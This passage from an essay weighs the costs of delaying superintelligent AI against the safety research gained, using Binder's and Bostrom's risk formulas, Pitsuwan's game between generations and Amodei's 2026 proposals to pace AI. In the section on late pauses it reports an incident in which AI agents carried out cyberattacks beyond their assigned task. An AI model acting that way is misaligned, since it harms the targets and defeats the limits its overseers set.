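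McAleese guesses that each year of AI safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. He assumes that the risk would have been 50% if somebody had built superintelligence in 2022, and that solving the problem would take fifty years. With these estimates, which he calls very uncertain, a year's delay is worthwhile even if the background risk is ten times the level in the example. The best wait also depends on whether progress stays steady or slows. If the risk falls by one percentage point every year, the best wait is fifty years and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving. If it instead falls each year by 2% of the remaining risk, which is the same speed at first, the best wait is about 118 years and the chance is 85%.

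Slower progress does not always justify a longer wait. If the initial risk is 10%, the best wait is about 8 years when the rate of progress, λ, is 50% a year, 38 years when it is 3%, and 10 years when it is 1%. Below about 0.9% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile.

### Adding a discount rate

Valued as before, with no residual risk, going ahead now is worth (1 − p)/ρ. Waiting a little longer has two advantages. People enjoy some more life before the gamble, and the gamble gets safer. It also has two costs, the background risk and the postponement of everything that comes after success. Multiplied by ρ, the advantages and costs balance when

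ρ + λp = (r + ρ)(1 − p)

which gives

p = r / (r + ρ + λ)

With no safety progress, this reduces to the earlier formula for the tolerable transition risk. The table shows the risk at which waiting should stop when r is 0.1%.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | No safety progress | λ = 1% | λ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything below 100% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0.90% |
| 3% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.76% |

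The discount rate matters much less in deciding how long to wait than in choosing between AI now and no AI ever. If safety improves by 10% a year, someone who discounts at zero and someone who discounts at 3% should both be willing to wait until the risk is around 1%.

### Whose welfare sets the length of the wait

In another essay from 2003, about what is lost by delaying technology, Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He estimated that each second's delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even ten million years is less than 1% of the time available.

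In 2026, Bostrom found that people alive today often do best with a delay of a few years or less. This differs from the claim about ten million years because that claim counts all possible future people, who can wait, whereas living people die during a delay. The 2003 essay already noted that anyone who focuses on living people has to balance safety against speed.

The claim about ten million years also assumes that waiting is not dangerous. In the running example, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies only about eleven years of delay, because the background risk that builds up over that time cancels the gain.

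Bostrom's formula for living people resembles Binder's, but uses a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause instead of the background risk. Waiting should stop when p falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The table assumes that success brings lives of 1,400 years and that λ is 10%.

| What matters | Risk at which waiting should stop | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
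|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of someone with 8 years left | 55% | none |
| Life expectancy of someone with 40 years left | 19% | about 9 years |
| Life expectancy of someone with 70 years left | 12% | about 14 years |
| Humanity's survival | 1% | about 39 years |

If the risk starts at 10%, all three people in the table should want AI at once, while waiting 23 years would still be best for humanity's survival. They should want it at once only because it might give them much longer lives, the same hope that produced the 97% threshold. The protection in the netting argument gives living people no reason to rush. If AI removed only the background risk, the person with forty years left should wait until p was about 0.8%, which is slightly longer than humanity as a whole should wait.

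The assumption of constant death rates also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. With that rate in the formula, waiting should stop when the risk falls to about 6.5%, so living people as a group would gain from a short wait even if the risk started at 10%. That threshold would rise slowly as they aged.

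### Who pays for waiting

Waiting harms the old and the ill first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still argues for slowing down, although a slower schedule will leave some families in the position his was in if he is right about the cures.

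Waiting also exposes young, healthy people to the background risk, which adds up to 2.3% over 23 years. That risk would be higher if the world became more dangerous, which Bostrom thinks is more likely than a sudden improvement when AI is close to superintelligence. If the background risk doubled to 0.2% a year, waiting should stop when the transition risk reaches 2%, after about 16 years.

Ordinary medicine could make waiting less risky. Bostrom imagines learning that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without advanced AI. Most people could then wait fifty years for a safer launch with no greater risk of death than they now face in ten.

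### Pausing when researchers can learn the most

A delay helps only if people use it well, and some years may be far more useful than others. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months once researchers can examine such a system. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year before it slows. He therefore recommends moving quickly to the point where such a system exists and pausing briefly before full deployment. Suppose a year's pause then would halve a 10% risk, while a year's pause today would cut it by a twentieth. The later pause would remove ten times as much risk for the same year of exposure.

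Part of the benefit of waiting would be information. In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker begins with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. If it passes one test, the average falls to about 20%, and a second pass lowers it to about 12%. If it fails the first test, the average rises to about 80%. These averages can change even if the system stays the same. So launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is better than fixing a launch date, provided the people in charge really would wait.

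A late pause leaves some risk in place because a system can do damage before anyone deploys it. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. If a much more capable system behaved the same way during its tests, the transition risk could come during the pause instead of after it.

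### The asteroid-deflection dilemma

The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) considered a similar question about timing in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*. They asked whether governments should prepare rockets and nuclear explosives to push dangerous asteroids off course. An impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happens about once every 500,000 years, but the same technology could also push an asteroid towards the Earth. Sagan and Ostro calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. With a full catalogue of some 2,000 large asteroids, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one.

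The defence would protect people against a rare and distant danger by creating an earlier one. Sagan called this the "asteroid deflection dilemma". Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* recounts his comparison with the ancient Sicilian city of Camarina, whose people drained a marsh for their health and so let in the enemies who destroyed them.

Sagan and Ostro recommended searching for dangerous asteroids before building a system to deflect them. A thirty-year telescope survey costing about $300 million could find more than 95% of the asteroids at least a kilometre across. It would probably give decades of warning, and by then safer and cheaper ways to deflect an asteroid might exist. Humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting to build until the survey found a real threat.

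Binder's rule gives the same advice. If we treat a catastrophic impact like extinction, the background risk is 0.0002% a year. If people could make deflection technology safer by 10% a year, they should not build it in advance until the risk of disastrous misuse fell to about 1 in 50,000. Nobody knows the actual risk. Sagan and Ostro thought it was probably much higher than the risk of a natural impact. Ord also suspects it is higher, though he considers misuse extremely unlikely. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the danger does not deserve much concern.

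Their case for waiting depends on early warning. They made an exception for comets from the far edge of the solar system, which might arrive with only a few months' warning, although they thought a defence against those would be unaffordable and even riskier. An engineered pandemic is more like such a comet than a catalogued asteroid. If protection against it required superintelligence, it would be too late for a government to start building one when the first patients fell ill. The government could still begin with early detection, as telescopes provide for asteroids. For example, it could sample wastewater for new diseases, which helps against pandemics and carries little danger of its own.

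### How a pause can fail

The formulas assume that someone can choose to wait and that safety improves during the wait. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. The table groups them by how they would change the calculation.

| Effect | Failures on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| Safety improves less than people hoped | Badly designed rules replace research with paperwork. AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers. Extremism and polarization make careful policy impossible. |
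| Development continues anyway | Work moves underground, to less careful companies, to less cooperative states or to the military. Countries cheat on an agreement or fight over accusations of cheating. |
| The eventual transition is riskier | Computer hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. The campaign makes governments see AI as a strategic prize. |
| The years of waiting are more dangerous | Existing AI systems and other threats go unchecked. A recession breeds conflict. The machinery for enforcing the pause makes governments more totalitarian. |
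| People ignore later warnings | A pause comes too early and looks pointless, or nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows. |
| The pause never ends | A short moratorium hardens into a permanent ban. |

He gives no probabilities for these failures, and he sees possible side benefits, such as more money for safety research. In the running example, a ten-year pause should cut the transition risk from 10% to 3.7%, but it would break even if the risk fell only to 9.1%. Failures would have to cancel about six-sevenths of the safety gain before the pause did more harm than good. That margin is wide, but it could disappear if capability leapt suddenly when the pause ended, or if the work moved to a developer with much lower standards.

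A permanent ban has a different drawback, since the background risk would continue indefinitely. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because each group of decision-makers might prefer to leave the launch to the next. He thinks competition would usually prevent such delays, though it might not if a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

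Competition also means that one developer's restraint may not delay AI at all. A leading company can safely wait only as long as its lead lasts, which Bostrom puts at a few months. If λ is 10%, waiting six months would lower a 10% risk to 9.5%. That half-point reduction is about ten times the added background risk, so the wait is worthwhile, but it is far shorter than 23 years. A government moratorium could last longer and an international ban longer still, but both are exposed to more of the failures in the table. As a middle option, he suggests a limited agreement under which the United States and China would stop large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

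Standard investment theory predicts that people facing extreme uncertainty will wait. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, even though both acknowledge the risk of global catastrophe. It models their rivalry as a game in which each wants to move first. Suppose the transition risk is 5% if both countries wait and 10% if either one races. A country that waits while its rival races faces the same 10% risk and also loses the prize, so once one country races, the other has no selfish reason to wait.

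Rivals may also judge the background risk differently. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war would go ahead once the transition risk fell to about 9%, rather than waiting for it to reach 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 8% could then do harm, because it would lead that government to go ahead immediately instead of waiting.

### A game between generations

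Generations can also race one another. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, studies a game in which each generation lives for two periods, youth and old age. The young decide whether to use a technology that may be dangerous. Only the young benefit, but a catastrophe would also hurt the old.

If the next generation is going to use the technology anyway, the present one may as well take the benefit first. But it also has a reason to hold back, because each use that goes well makes the next generation bolder, and the present one will live with the consequences in old age. Depending on what generations expect of each other, they may use the technology too much or too little.

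Suppose the benefit is a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe, a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each time it is used, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. The table shows how high the probability that the technology is dangerous can be before people should stop using it.

| Type of catastrophe | Generations that care only about themselves | A planner who counts every generation |
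|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 44% to 61%, depending on expectations | 48% |
| Irreversible | 22% to 29%, depending on expectations | 7% |

When the damage is permanent, a generation no longer has a motive to act first, because it will still be suffering in old age from any catastrophe it causes. Its cut-off is still at least three times the planner's because it ignores everyone who comes later. The transition to AI is closer to this case than to one with reversible damage, although in Pitsuwan's model later generations survive to suffer the damage, whereas extinction would leave no later generations.

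In this game, people learn about the technology only by using it, so a generation that waits leaves its successors as uncertain as it was. Binder's rule rests on the opposite assumption, that the risk falls while development waits. Which assumption is better for AI depends on how much researchers can learn from systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### The proposals to pace AI in 2026

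In his September essay, Amodei argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Amodei would slow down while models are still fairly weak, whereas Bostrom would move quickly now and pause near the end, when he expects safety research to be most productive.

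The proposal is not a halt. As The Indian Express explains, it has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
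3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during the slowdown.

If "greatly reduce" means halving the risk in two years, λ would have to be about 35%. He offers no measurement to support that number, but a much lower λ would still justify waiting two years. In the running example, waiting two years adds about 0.18 percentage points of background risk. At a λ of 10%, it would lower the transition risk by 1.8 points, ten times the added risk. At 35%, with the death rates that Bostrom assumes, even someone with forty years left who wanted to maximise their life expectancy would favour waiting about fifteen months.

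In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. That is a good reason not to treat the 10% as a constant, though people's choices can also raise it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make the danger acceptable. He also objects that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, it pushes its rivals to race too. If so, Anthropic's example may improve safety each year but leave fewer years before superintelligence arrives.

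It is uncertain whether anyone will wait. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Outside evaluators can start work without either government, but their work would delay AI only if companies acted on the findings.

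### Compensation and a say in the decision

If developers went ahead at a 10% risk, it would be very hard to compensate the people who bore it. At Jones's $250,000 per year of life, the 3.2 expected years that a forty-year-old would lose are worth $800,000, or about twenty years of the average American's consumption. Later generations get most of the protection, so it would be natural for them to pay. People alive today could collect in advance by investing less and consuming more, which would leave later generations poorer but safer. However, no economy could bring forward twenty years of consumption for everyone.

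Pitsuwan suggests that future research might look at a Pigouvian tax between generations, which charges people for the harm they do to others. Such a tax would work better as a reason to wait than as compensation, because nobody can collect a fine or receive a payment after extinction. A government would therefore have to charge developers for the risk before they took it.

Waiting would remove much of the need for compensation. At a transition risk of 1%, a person who was forty when the transition began could expect 39.6 more years with AI and 39.2 without it. Anyone with more than about twenty years left to live would gain. The main losers would be the people who grew old or died during the wait. Governments can help them by paying for medical research and better care, though these would not replace a cure that came too late.

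It is harder to decide how much say each generation should have, because the right split of votes depends on who benefits. In Pitsuwan's game, the old share the danger and get nothing from the technology, so they always vote against it. If the catastrophe is temporary, giving the old equal power leads to too little experimentation, and the best arrangement gives the young more than half the votes. If AI lengthens lives, however, the old may be its strongest supporters, and extra votes for the young would favor waiting. If AI offers only protection from extinction, the old have the least to gain from an early launch, and their votes would delay it.
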